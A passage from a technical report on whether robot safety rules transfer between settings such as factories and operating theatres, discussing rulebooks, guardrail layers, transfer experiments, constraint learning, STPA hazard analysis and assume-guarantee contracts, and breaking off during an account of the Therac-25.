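None of the four tests involved surgery or a factory. The two designs that rely most on language models adapt to a new place with the least human work, but they can produce a wrong local rule without anyone noticing. An engineer who writes the limits by hand is slower and will probably leave out hazards that seem too obvious to mention.

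### When the robot mistakes the room

A hospital robot might choose between the strict rule and the surgical one by recognising the room it is in. It could then mistake the kitchen for an operating theatre and apply the surgical rule there, because both rooms have steel tables, bright lights and people in caps and gloves.

If "at_site" and "enabled" depend on a real surgical plan and a real switch, this mistake is harmless. A kitchen has neither, so both conditions are false and the surgical rule forbids exactly what the strict one does. The danger comes from a shortcut such as:

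G((sharp ∧ near) → theatre)

With this rule, a robot that misreads the room may bring a knife right up to a cook. An exception should therefore depend on the facts that justify it, not on the name of the place. Requiring two conditions is also safer than requiring one, provided they can't fail for the same reason. If the robot wrongly judges each condition to be true once in 1,000 cases and the errors are independent, it will be wrong about both once in a million cases. But both may well be wrong together if a single camera model estimates them.

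If the robot mistakes an operating theatre for a kitchen, it applies the strict rule and refuses to bring the blade to the patient. The surgeon notices at once and can correct the robot or cut by hand. The patient may spend longer under anaesthetic, but this is usually better than an unexpected cut, and people are more likely to notice a refusal in time. The strict rule should therefore be the default whenever the robot is unsure where it is.

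Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, argue for the same default over time. If evidence that a restriction no longer applies is missing or out of date, the restriction should stay active while the robot checks again or asks. In their example, someone interrupts a robot while it is rinsing paint out of a cloth. A record that the cloth is "cleaned" does not prove that the paint is gone, so the robot should check the cloth or take another one before wiping a light-coloured chair. For the same reason, permission to cut should expire when the surgeon releases the switch or the patient moves.

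The default needs an exception for operations already under way. If the robot becomes unsure of the room while its blade is inside the patient, standing still already breaks the strict rule. A filter that enforced the rule would pull the blade out, perhaps through healthy tissue. If the robot loses evidence during an operation, it should enter the safe state for that stage, and the strict rule should apply again only after the tool is clear of the patient.

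In some pairs of rules, also, neither is stricter, because each forbids something the other allows or requires. A kitchen's rules may require a robot to wipe up every spill immediately, while an operating theatre's rules may forbid it to touch anything that isn't sterile. If a robot finds a spill and doesn't know where it is, it can't follow both rules and should probably ask someone.

### When rules conflict

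RoboGuard joins all its safety constraints with "and", so a plan must satisfy every one, which is impossible if two conflict. At a disaster site, for example, a robot in a narrow corridor may have to get out of the way of firefighters when the only space to move into is a hazardous room it must stay out of. RoboGuard ranks safety above the user's wishes, but it has no way to rank one safety rule above another.

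*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to separate general rules from local knowledge in self-driving cars. Each rule in a rulebook scores every possible outcome by how badly it breaks that rule, with zero for no violation. The rulebook ranks the rules by priority but may leave some pairs unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for each rule on which it scores worse, it scores better on some higher-priority rule.

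Take a delivery robot with three rules. The most important is not to collide with people. Below it are keeping half a metre away from people and staying out of marked areas, and the general rulebook does not rank these two against each other. The robot has two possible routes:

| Route | Collision | Distance rule broken by | Marked area entered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0.2 m | 0 m |
| B | None | 0 m | 1 m |

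Under the general rulebook, neither route is better. Hospital staff can rank the marked-area rule above the distance rule if the area is sterile, and the robot then takes route A. In a warehouse where the marks only show where pallets go, staff can reverse that ranking, and the robot takes route B. Neither site has to rewrite the other rules, and neither can accidentally make a collision acceptable.

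Censi and colleagues show that a local team can refine a rulebook without reversing any of its existing preferences. The team can rank two rules that had no order between them, add a new rule below the existing ones, or merge rules of equal rank. This would let a company keep one rulebook for all its cars and add the priorities of each country or region. In machinery standards, by contrast, the standard for one kind of machine overrides the general one.

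The same property limits what a local team can do, so a rulebook can transfer between domains only if its top rules are general. If the general rulebook ranks "keep sharp tools away from people" above "carry out the task", no refinement can allow surgery, because that would mean reversing the order. The team would have to replace the rule. The rulebook's writers can avoid this by putting an aim at the top, such as preventing injury that no treatment justifies, and leaving the means to lower levels.

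*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) later applied the idea to a car's controls. Its controller tries to satisfy every rule and, when it can't, relaxes the rules in order of priority. Somebody still has to choose that order, and the controller will follow it even if it is a bad one.

### Arguments for and against separate layers

Separate layers are easier to inspect. A hospital's safety officer can read RuleGraph's six principles in a minute and check the four conditions in the surgical formula, but nobody can read or check an exception that a model learned during training in this way. Separate layers are also easier to replace, as the tests with new rules for RoboGuard and the air-hockey layer suggest.

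Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a third argument, about responsibility, in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in AI-driven robots. They divide a robot into four layers: the hardware that touches the world, the operating system and communications, the decision-making algorithms, and the cloud services and data. They argue that this division separates responsibilities and helps investigators trace how a failure spreads. If a surgical robot cuts a nurse, investigators could check whether the surgeon's plan marked the wrong region, the sensors missed the nurse's hand or the motion controller overshot. With a single model that turns images into movements, they may never find the cause.

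But Feng and colleagues also observe that failures rarely stay in the layer where they begin. Sinha and colleagues warn that layers can cause harm together even if each works as designed, because they represent the world differently or work at different speeds. Suppose the layer that grounds the rules updates its map once a second, while the motion layer enforces the resulting boundary 1,000 times a second. A person walking at 1.6 m/s can be 1.6 metres from where the map shows them, so the motion layer enforces a boundary in the wrong place even though it is working as designed.

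A layer can also check the wrong thing. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The planned path keeps the arm clear of the pitcher, so the collision check passes, but the cord pulls the pitcher off the table. They also cite 30 trials of a system that infers rules from a four-legged robot's camera images. The remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or putting the boundary in the wrong place, never from failing to enforce a correct boundary. This suggests that connecting general rules to local facts needs more testing than enforcing the resulting boundary.

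The most serious objection is that, as Sinha and colleagues suggest, guardrails for generalist robots may need to be "safety generalists", with an understanding as broad as the robot's range of tasks. To apply the sharp-tool rule in a home, the guardrail has to recognise a broken glass, the lid of a tin and a snapped plastic spoon as sharp. A short list of rules can therefore depend on a large model that nobody can inspect. RoboGuard failed on a similar task, when its model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

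A guardrail like this may also have the same gaps in knowledge as the robot's planner. Ravichandran and colleagues used GPT-4o both to plan and to write the constraints, and Taheri and colleagues used one model for every part of RuleGraph. Keeping the user's instruction from the guardrail prevents one shared cause of failure. But if the model hasn't learned that a certain cleaning fluid is flammable, the guardrail won't catch the planner's mistake.

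Local engineering knowledge can cover part of this gap. Feng and colleagues point out that a guardrail that only checks text can't determine whether an action is within the limits of the hardware and the surroundings, and that an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement. They want developers to check each action against physical constraints as well, and to choose safeguards that suit the robot and its risks. A force limit set for one procedure works even if the AI model's interpretation of the scene is wrong, but it won't stop the robot from pressing gently on the wrong patient.

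These objections are strongest against testing the layers only one at a time. They give little reason to put the rules and local facts back into a single model, which can misread a room or overlook a cord just as easily, and whose mistake would be harder to find. Developers can keep the layers separate and still test the whole robot at the site where it will work.

### Permission for one robot at one site

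Eide and Holt propose separate approvals for each robot, task and site, which would make such site-specific evidence a condition for autonomous work. Each approval would name a person responsible for the local facts. The same robot could be allowed to deliver meals on its own in one care home but only under supervision in another. For the surgical rule, a hospital could record who defines the planned region, who may hold the switch and which version of the software it tested.

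The scheme also limits a robot's actions according to how closely it touches people. If the robot physically assists someone, a person must supervise it live. In clinical tasks such as surgery, it may only assist healthcare staff, and the action remains theirs. These limits resemble the "enabled" condition, except that good performance would never remove them.

A new approval would be provisional at first. For a robot that works near people in an institution without physically assisting them, Eide and Holt suggest at least 400 supervised hours at the site, no unresolved serious incident, and at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours because of the robot's behaviour, which allows one intervention in 400 hours. A minor injury or near miss would automatically suspend the approval.

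This is only a proposal, and Eide and Holt describe the thresholds as informed suggestions that nobody has validated. A 400-hour site test could reveal a map that is often wrong or a rule that blocks the nurses' usual route, but it would reveal very little about a dangerous fault that occurs once in a million hours. The test can therefore complement the reliability requirements in machinery standards but can't replace them.

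## Do safety rules learned in one setting work in another?

Testing every robot for hundreds of hours at every new site is expensive, so developers want to know in advance whether rules learned elsewhere will hold. Researchers study this by letting a system learn safety rules in one setting and then trying them in another. Depending on the study, the two settings may differ in the type of risk, the planning problem, a numerical limit, the robot's body or the task. Success with one of these changes is weak evidence of success with the others.

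### A new type of risk

*SAFEMIND* (2025) tests whether rules drawn from one type of risk help with another. It uses GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to plan a robot's actions from a picture and an instruction. The test cases cover three types of risk. Some instructions are dangerous in themselves, such as pouring hot water near a dog. Others are harmless in themselves but become dangerous because of the surroundings, such as switching on a microwave with a cat inside. In the third type, the robot does harmless steps in a dangerous order, such as turning on the stove before there is water in the pot.

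A language model makes each rule by rewriting a risky task as a general warning. The prompt specifies that the warning should leave out the particular objects and give both a cause and a consequence. For example, the model turns an instruction to put a hairdryer in a bath with a dog into "Don't use electrical appliances near water; this can cause electric shock." When the robot receives an instruction, the system looks up the three stored rules closest to it in meaning, a small model discards any irrelevant ones, and the planner reads the rest.

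The researchers built four stores of 300 rules each. Three each drew on a different type of risk, and the fourth drew equally on all three. The table shows how often the robot acted without breaking any safety constraint. The first row comes from a separate experiment that used the same planner without a store or safety checks, so comparisons with it are approximate.

| Source of the rules | Dangerous instructions | Dangerous surroundings | Dangerous order |
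|---|---|---|---|
| No store or safety checks | 18.6% | 37.2% | 54.5% |
| Dangerous instructions | 58.6% | 72.3% | 65.5% |
| Dangerous surroundings | 41.0% | 75.7% | 65.4% |
| Dangerous order | 32.4% | 64.4% | 70.4% |
| Equal mix of all three | 56.2% | 76.6% | 77.6% |

Each single-source store did better than the others on its own type of risk. For example, the robot was safe in 32.4 per cent of the cases with dangerous instructions when it used rules about order, compared with 58.6 per cent when it used rules made from such instructions. It completed harmless tasks about equally often with every store.

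The researchers conclude that narrow sets of rules transfer poorly. The first row suggests a milder conclusion, because even rules from the wrong setting were much better than none. With rules from dangerous instructions, the robot was safe in 72.3 per cent of the cases with dangerous surroundings, almost as often as with rules made for those cases. Transfer in the opposite direction was much weaker. With rules from dangerous surroundings, the robot was safe in 41.0 per cent of the cases with dangerous instructions, compared with 58.6 per cent with rules made for those cases. Rules from one setting may therefore work well in a second setting even if rules from the second work less well in the first.

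The mixed store did best on two of the three types of risk, although it had only 100 rules for each type. Its lead on dangerous surroundings is less than one percentage point and could easily be due to chance. It leads by 7.2 points on dangerous order, but the benchmark has only 498 such tasks, and 300 of them went into the order store. At most 198 were left for the test, so the lead is at most about 14 tasks.

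General rules sometimes protect against hazards they weren't written to cover, but not reliably. In one case, the instruction was to put a heavy vase on a table where a cat was lying. The system retrieved a rule about placing heavy objects so that they don't fall. The planner did not identify the danger to the cat, but it avoided the cat anyway because it looked for a more stable place.

The researchers left time limits out of the stores because they found them hard to generalise. The number of steps a robot may take to finish cooking rice depends on the type of rice and the heat of the stove, so the limit has to come with the task. This fits the division between a rule's form and its parameters.

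Leaving out the particular objects can also make a rule too broad for some settings. The rule about electrical appliances and water makes sense in a bathroom, but surgeons routinely use electrical instruments on wet tissue. Because the rule gives electric shock as the consequence, instead of only prohibiting the combination, a hospital engineer at least knows to check whether the instrument's insulation prevents shock.

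The system also did well on SafeAgentBench, another group's benchmark for robots in simulated homes. It refused 73.3 per cent of the dangerous tasks that the benchmark describes in detail, while the best of five other systems refused 37.0 per cent. However, the Beijing researchers had used examples from existing benchmarks, including SafeAgentBench, as starting points for their own tasks, so the two sets are related. They also did not run their system on SafeAgentBench without the store, so the result doesn't show how much the rules contributed.

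### A new planning problem

*SafeGen-LLM* reports "cross-domain" safety, but its domains are families of formal puzzles. Each family defines the objects, the possible actions and what each action requires. In Ferry, a boat carries cars between locations. In Spanner, a worker collects spanners and tightens nuts. The researchers added safety constraints to each family. In Spanner, for example, the worker must not tighten the second nut before the first.

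The language models first learned from hundreds of correct plans for each family. They then wrote their own plans, which an automatic checker scored. A correct plan received the full reward, and a plan that broke a safety constraint scored lower than one that failed to reach the goal, so a model could not gain by reaching the goal unsafely.

The cross-domain test used two models, each trained on all four families at once, and 50 new problems from each family. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, solved 88 to 100 per cent of the problems in each family and broke a safety constraint in at most 2 per cent. Llama-8B solved 78 to 94 per cent, with violations in at most 4 per cent. Before training, both had solved almost none. These figures may slightly understate the violations, because the checker stops at a plan's first error and misses any safety violation after it.

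The test problems were new, but the models had already practised on every family, with problems of the same size and the same kinds of constraint. The researchers could have tested transfer between families by training a model on three of them and testing it on the fourth. Without such a test, the results don't show that practice with ferries makes a model any safer with blocks.

Results from OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, tested for comparison, suggest that a model's skill in one family of problems poorly predicts its skill in another. Without special training, the model solved 94 per cent of the problems in Grippers, where a robot carries objects between rooms, but only 18 per cent of those in Blocksworld, where a robot stacks blocks.

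The researchers also changed how they presented the problems. Qwen3-14B had trained only on problems in a formal planning language. When it received the same problems in ordinary English, with the facts and rules unchanged, its average success rate fell from 95.5 to 84.0 per cent, and the number of plans that broke a safety constraint rose from 1 to 8 out of 200. Both counts are small, but a factory and a hospital also describe similar tasks in different words, so a planner could become less safe even where the rule is general.

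### New limits for the same rules

In *CORMA*, Ni, You and colleagues (2026) train a simulated robot on recorded data to earn a high reward while keeping several kinds of cost within separate budgets. One cost might count time in a marked area, and another speeding. After training, the researchers change only the budgets, setting combinations that do not appear in the data.

They measure how far a new combination is from the nearest familiar one:

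d = √(average of ((new budget − familiar budget) / familiar budget)²)

If the familiar budgets are 20 and 10 and the new ones are 10 and 10, the relative changes are one half and zero, and d is about 0.35. An earlier method far exceeded its budgets when several of them changed at once. Ni and colleagues use a separate model for each constraint to predict how much reward is realistic within its budget, then combine the predictions. They report that their method stays within unfamiliar budgets more reliably.

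A change in budgets is the easiest kind to study, because researchers can calculate how much two sets of budgets differ. No comparable formula measures how much a packing line differs from an operating theatre, so a developer can't tell in advance whether moving a robot from one to the other is a slight or a severe change.

### A new robot body

Robots with different bodies often need different movements to obey the same rule. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trained a single safety filter for several robots and tested it on one that was not used in training. The filter checks each movement a planner proposes and replaces it if it would lead to a collision.

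The filter relies on a value that describes how much room for manoeuvre the robot still has. Let h(s) be the distance between the robot and an obstacle in state s, with negative numbers for an overlap. The value is:

V(s) = max over all ways of moving, of the smallest h the robot will ever reach

If V is negative, the robot will hit the obstacle whatever it does. Suppose an arm that can't swerve moves towards a box at 0.5 m/s and can brake at 2.5 m/s². It needs 5 centimetres to stop. At a distance of 10 centimetres, V is 5 centimetres and the arm is safe. At 3 centimetres, V is minus 2 centimetres and a collision is certain. An arm that brakes twice as hard needs only 2.5 centimetres and would be safe at 3, so the same position and speed can be safe for one robot and unsafe for another.

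Nobody can calculate V exactly for a robot with a dozen joints and a camera view, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate it. The network represents an arm as a chain of links, each with a position, orientation and speed, and relates each link to nearby parts of the scene. Because the chain can have any length, the same network works for arms with six or seven joints. A second network proposes the safest movement, and the robot makes that movement instead whenever the planned one gets a negative score.

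Tabbara and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation, with five two-armed robots and five tabletop tasks such as stacking bowls. They put a drinks box in the robot's way and used a planner that ignored the box. They trained the filter on four robots and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each robot had been the test robot.

They used four measures. The collision rate is the share of trials in which the robot, or an object it holds, touches the box at least once. The success rate is the share in which it completes the task. The intervention rate is the average share of control steps in which the filter replaces the planned movement. The contact force is the median force during contact in each trial, averaged across all trials, with trials without a collision counted as zero.

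On unfamiliar robots, the filter lowered the average collision rate from 64.1 to 49.8 per cent. It intervened in 9.2 per cent of steps, and the average force fell from 179.6 to 102.9 newtons. On robots it had trained with, the collision rate was 39.8 per cent.

The force fell partly because more trials had no collision. Dividing the force by the collision rate gives an average of about 280 newtons per collision without the filter, 207 with the filter on unfamiliar robots and 285 with it on familiar ones. On familiar robots, collisions were therefore less frequent with the filter but no less forceful. The lower figure for unfamiliar robots may be partly due to chance, because the results varied widely.

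The averages also hide large differences between robots:

| Robot | Collisions without filter | Collisions, robot used in training | Collisions, robot left out | Success without filter | Success, robot left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% | 42.5% | 40.0% | 32.8% | 30.0% |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4% | 13.3% | 44.4% | 24.0% | 4.0% |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0% | 57.1% | 60.4% | 40.4% | 45.2% |
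| UR5-WSG | 61.2% | 56.9% | 48.4% | 37.2% | 38.8% |
| Piper | 51.6% | 29.3% | 56.0% | 26.8% | 29.2% |

When the filter had not trained on Piper, the robot collided more often with the filter than without it. A company that installed the filter on a Piper because of its good average would have made the robot more dangerous. With Aloha-AgileX, collisions fell by 22 points, but the robot almost stopped completing its tasks, so some of the drop may have come from the robot doing very little.

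Franka-Panda is the hardest test of the method because it has seven joints per arm, while the other four robots have six. With the filter, its collision rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 14 of 250 trials. When the researchers removed the features that describe the body and its position relative to the scene, Franka-Panda collided more often than with no filter. This suggests that the filter needs detailed information about the body to work on a new robot. Even with these features, Franka-Panda hit the box in 96 per cent of trials in two of the five tasks.

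Two robots, ARX-X5 and UR5-WSG, had fewer collisions when the filter had not trained on them. There is no obvious reason why leaving a robot out of training should help, so the differences between training runs are probably large. Each combination of four robots had only one training run.

Training on more robots seems to help. Filters trained on one robot reduced the collision rate on other robots to 54.4 per cent, while those trained on four reduced it to 49.8 per cent. The filters trained on four robots also started with four times as many recorded movements, so the extra data may explain part of the gain.

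The robots described as "unfamiliar" may also not be entirely new to the filter, which builds on an existing vision model, HoloBrain-0, whose training data may have included all five robots. The researchers have not tested the filter on real hardware, where speed could be a problem. One full calculation takes 73 milliseconds, but the robot needs a decision every 40. The simulation can be paused during the calculation, but a real arm moving at 0.5 m/s would travel almost 4 centimetres in that time.

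The robot's body changed, but the tasks, tables and rule stayed the same. The obstacle was the same drinks box every time, so the filter never had to identify which objects to avoid. The experiment shows that learned collision avoidance can partly transfer to a new body. It doesn't test whether the robot could determine that it should avoid a nurse's hand but may touch the patient's.

### Rules inferred from what experts avoid

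Filters and planners need someone to define what counts as unsafe. People often forget to mention rules that seem obvious, such as not breaking the plates while clearing the table. A robot could instead infer these rules by watching experts. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) posed the problem of finding one constraint shared by several tasks. Its example is a self-driving car that must avoid the scene of an accident, wherever it is going.

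Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, developed a method that works with neural networks. It starts from the idea that if an expert passes up a faster or easier way to do a task, that way is probably forbidden. The method needs recordings of the expert and a formula for the reward, such as points for finishing quickly. It then alternates between two steps. A learner finds the most rewarding behaviour that the current constraint allows, and the method picks a new constraint that best separates the learner from the expert:

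ĉ = the constraint c that maximises J(learner, c) − J(expert, c)

J is a behaviour's total penalty under c. If the learner takes a shortcut that the expert avoids, the new constraint penalises it, and the learner has to find another way.

A safety rule learned from recordings of only one task can be far too strict. Suppose a kitchen floor is a three-by-three grid of squares, and the middle one is wet. In the recorded task, the expert walks up the left side, using three squares. A learner that tries a bit of everything will visit all nine, so the easiest way to tell it from the expert is to forbid the six squares the expert didn't use. The robot then couldn't do any task on the right side of the kitchen.

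The expert's behaviour in other tasks corrects this. In the second task, the expert walks along the top row, which shows that two more squares are allowed. In the third, the expert goes down the right side and back along the bottom, which shows that another three are allowed. Only the wet square remains forbidden. Kim and colleagues' method excludes any constraint that would penalise an expert's behaviour in any of the tasks.

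The tasks have to give the expert a reason to break the rule. If crossing the middle never saves time, we can't infer a rule from the expert staying out of it. Recovering the exact constraint can also take a lot of data. One condition that guarantees it requires as many different expert behaviours as the number of positions multiplied by the number of possible actions, so a floor with 100 squares and four directions of movement would need 400. Kim and colleagues therefore aim only for a constraint under which the robot does the task at least as well as the expert and about as safely. They tested the method in simulation.

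A later paper, *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), identifies a problem with transfer between robot bodies. These methods learn the states from which failure has become unavoidable (those with a negative V in the collision example), rather than which states are failures. An expert using the arm with strong brakes may safely come within 3 centimetres of the box at 0.5 m/s. A robot with the weaker brakes that learns from these recordings will treat this as safe and hit the box. The paper suggests learning constraints from features that do not depend on how the robot moves, which could separate the meaning of a rule from the mechanics of following it.

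*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses Kim and colleagues' method to train a type of safety filter. People don't have to label unsafe states by hand, but the filter may have the same dependence on the robot that the expert used.

*ILCL* (2025) describes a more demanding test. Its method learns constraints on the order and timing of events, which the researchers then apply in new, randomly generated environments. They train a new behaviour for each environment, so the test shows whether the constraint itself transfers rather than a memorised route. However, every method is given a list in advance of the environment features that matter for the true constraint. A robot that moves to a new industry has no such list, and a feature that was irrelevant in a factory, such as whether a person is under anaesthetic, may be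 essential in a hospital.

### No test between factory and surgery

There seems to be no published experiment in which a robot learned safety rules from manufacturing and then had to apply them in surgery, or the reverse. The closest result is probably that robot constitutions slightly improved performance on written questions about injuries, most of them from everyday accidents.

Combining the results of the experiments above doesn't fill the gap, because each experiment changed one thing and kept most of the others constant. A move from a factory to an operating theatre changes the robot's body, the task, the types of risk, the limits and the wording of instructions all at once, and these changes can interact. For example, a robot might detect a hazard in a new setting and correctly predict how its new arm will move, but still fail because the usual way of avoiding the hazard, such as pulling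 the arm back, would injure the patient.

None of the experiments tested a rule that becomes wrong in the new setting, either. In the collision tests, the box was always something to avoid, and in the planning tests, the constraints for each puzzle were always correct. The rules in the Beijing stores could be irrelevant to a task, but the researchers included no tasks in which following a rule would cause harm. They acknowledge that mismatched rules can lead to false safety judgements. For surgery, we would need to know how often a robot detects that "keep blades away from people" no longer applies as written, and how often it wrongly drops a rule that still applies.

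Combining recordings from both industries might not solve this, because Kim and colleagues assume that the same safety constraint applies to every task. If the recordings showed factory workers who never let a blade touch a person and surgeons who cut patients, the method would have to exclude any constraint that penalises the surgeons. The factory robot would then lose the simple rule against touching people with a blade, which it needs. Mixing domains with different rules can therefore make a learned rule too lenient, even though varied tasks within one domain make an over-strict rule more accurate.

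The method could avoid this only if the recordings included the facts that justify the exception, such as the planned cutting region and the surgeon's switch. It could then learn the surgical exception without weakening the factory robot's rule. Someone would still have to know that these facts matter and record them, even in the factory, where they never change.

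## How can a general rule be told from a local assumption?

Engineers easily overlook a fact that never changes where they work, such as that nobody on a factory floor is under anaesthetic. Methods from safety engineering and statistics can help find such facts, and they combine into a four-step procedure. Engineers look for situations in which following the rule does harm, record the facts the rule relies on, work out which causal links stay the same in the new domain, and test the rule in domains that played no part in its development. Each method has its own literature, but nobody seems to have tested the combination.

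### Finding commands that become unsafe

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Older hazard analysis methods look mainly for parts that break. STPA also covers accidents in which every part works correctly but the parts interact badly. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains this difference and applies STPA to a robot that assists with breast X-rays. STPA is useful for studying transfer between domains because a factory robot can work exactly as designed on a hospital ward and still hurt someone.

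Analysts first list the harms they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, which may be computers or people, that send commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe and what could cause a controller to give it then.

The *STPA Handbook* defines an unsafe control action as one that leads to a hazard "in a particular context and worst-case environment". Its main example is an aircraft's automatic braking, which is necessary after landing but can send the aircraft off the end of the runway during take-off. Nobody can judge the command without knowing the context, since engineers would never build in a command that was always unsafe.

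A command can be unsafe in four ways. Aircraft brakes, for example, can fail to come on after landing, come on during take-off, come on too late after touchdown, or release before the aircraft has slowed down enough. The handbook calls these four categories provably complete. However, they only prompt analysts to ask when braking would be harmful, and the analysts must still identify take-off as one of those times.

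The context in an unsafe control action often points to an assumption that holds only in one domain. "The arm backs away from a person" is harmless in most factory situations but dangerous while the arm is holding a patient. Factory engineers are unlikely to think of that context, so the analysts need to repeat the exercise with nurses and surgeons and compare the two lists.

The handbook also tells analysts to list an unsafe action even if a safeguard already exists, because the safeguard might fail. This is especially important before a move to a new site, which may not have the safeguard.

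### A surgical robot's brakes

*Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2015) applied STPA to RAVEN II, an open-source surgical research robot. The surgeon works at a console with a foot pedal. While the surgeon holds the pedal down, the brakes are off and the arms follow the surgeon's commands. When the surgeon releases the pedal, a separate safety processor applies the brakes. It also stops the robot if the control software no longer sends its regular signal.

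The researchers reviewed almost 1,500 accident reports on surgical robots and identified three hazards: unintended movement, collision or mechanical stress, and a robot that becomes unavailable or unresponsive during the operation. The brakes can contribute to all three:

| Brakes | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | Nobody has pressed stop or lifted the pedal, and the software has not stopped | The robot becomes unavailable during the operation |
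| Not applied | Somebody has pressed stop, or the software has stopped | The arms move unintentionally or collide |

An unnecessary stop rarely hurts anyone in a factory, so an analyst there might list only the second row. The first row shows that "stopping is safe" is an assumption. In a 2012 incident, a surgeon lost control of a da Vinci robot's arms about three and a half hours into a pancreas operation. The system error could not be cleared, and the team had to finish with open surgery.

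Alemzadeh and colleagues then corrupted values in RAVEN II's software to test its safeguards. Most of the 2,146 experiments had no visible effect or left incomplete records. In some, false motor commands made the arms jump so abruptly that cables broke, and each repair took almost an hour. Most of the hazards that the safeguards missed left the robot unresponsive, usually because of faulty communication between the software and the hardware.

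The original specification required the safety processor to monitor the motors and brakes, but the robot tested had no such monitoring. An engineer who relied on the specification would have counted on protection that did not exist. The experiments covered one research robot and can't show how often these faults occur in use, but they show that engineers should check assumptions on the actual machine as well as in its documents.

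STPA treats people as controllers too. *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World* (2024) uses it to examine what users might do wrong with a robot that helps patients recover. Moving a robot from a factory to a clinic changes who gives it commands, so analysts have to redo the analysis of user errors even if the robot stays the same.

### Recording where a rule applies

Developers of self-driving cars use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions a system is designed to operate in. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes a definition that covers the environment, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. An operational design domain is much narrower than an application domain. For example, a shuttle bus designed for dry roads leaves its operational design domain when snow starts to fall, even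 though it is still carrying passengers down the same street.

A robot's developers could use the same kind of description to record that they designed a rule for level floors, good light and trained adults. But the categories in such a description also reflect the domain it was first written for. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains why the car industry's descriptions did not suit farm machinery. A towed sprayer can be more than 48 metres wide, and work such as mowing changes the field while the machine is in it. Farm machines also rarely drive faster than 20 km/h, so they can stop within a short distance.

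A form made for cars is unlikely to include a question about whether the crop has already been cut. A form made for warehouses is unlikely to include one about whether people can move out of the way or have a drip attached to them, so a hospital that fills it in carefully may still miss the assumption that matters most.

The car standard ISO 26262 has a procedure for a "safety element out of context", a part whose final use the developer doesn't know. *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage* (2024), a paper on chip design, describes the procedure. The developer assumes a context, including what the rest of the vehicle will do, and designs the part for it. Later checks must show that the part is consistent with the requirements of its actual context.

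According to the paper, engineers can verify such a part once, across all its possible configurations, and then use it in any context. This is realistic for a chip with ten on–off settings, which has 1,024 configurations. Nobody can list every configuration of a hospital ward, so a robot's developer would have to state the assumptions and leave the hospital to check them. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) likewise argues that a system's safety needs to be assured again whenever its operating context changes.

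Robot software increasingly reaches users who don't know its developers. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes an online shop where Unitree offers ready-made movements, or skills, for several of its two-legged and four-legged robots. There is no accepted standard for signing or auditing a skill's origin. The survey recommends that each skill come with a description of its preconditions, its expected effects and the physical abilities it needs. The consultants writing for A3 similarly advise suppliers moving from cars to machinery to define the intended use, operating assumptions and limits on integration.

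### Assumptions as contracts

Software engineers can write assumptions more precisely as an assume-guarantee contract:

A → G

Under the contract, the component ensures the guarantee G whenever the assumption A is true, but need not do so otherwise. Before engineers combine components, they have to show that each one's assumptions follow from the guarantees of the others or from facts about the site.

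Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from people, and its camera measures their positions with an error of at most 0.2 metres. The controller must then keep the robot at least 0.7 metres from each measured position. If the controller's developer assumes the measurements are exact and sets this distance to 0.5 metres, the robot may come as close as 0.3 metres to someone, even though the camera and the controller both meet their own specifications.

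*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) studies this kind of mistake with a simulated warehouse robot. The components for perception, localisation and driving have fixed contracts, and the engineers add a controller. The study tests whether a controller that meets only the delivery task's requirements will break the safety requirement because it ignores a tolerance like the camera's. The robot drives 12 metres at no more than 0.5 m/s while a worker crosses its path at 0.5 to 0.85 m/s. The worker moves much more slowly than the 1.6 m/s that engineers normally assume for a person walking towards an industrial robot, so passing this test would not show that the controller is safe around someone walking faster.

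A program can also check a contract against a robot's plans. In *VASO*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary tests show only that a skill worked in the cases tried. Their system has a language model write contracts for robot skills, rejects contradictory ones, and checks the resulting plans against safety rules. It uses each violation it finds to improve the contract. This helps with untested cases, but the check can't detect a missing rule or a fact left out of the model.

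Writing assumptions down also lets a robot detect when one has failed. *INPROVF* (2025) describes a robot that recognises an event its safety assumptions rule out. The system widens the assumptions to include the event and asks a language model for new skills so that the robot can continue its task. On a ward, the robot would also need something safe to do while it waits for the new skills.

Some assumptions fail gradually. Slides from the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) distinguish between assumptions that were wrong from the start and those that became wrong over time, and recommend using assumptions to find early signs of danger. Leveson's *Managing Operational Risk through an Assumption-Based Leading Safety Indicators Program* develops this approach. A warehouse whose robots rely on trained staff could count how many untrained visitors enter each week. If the number rises from zero to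 ten, the managers should review the robots' rules before anyone gets hurt.

### The Therac-25 as a broken contract

Leveson recounts in *Medical Devices* that the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had reused software from earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20.

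The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays, and a turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each. For electrons, magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current, because a metal filter absorbed much of the beam's output. If the machine used the X-ray current while the filter was out of place, the patient received an enormous dose.

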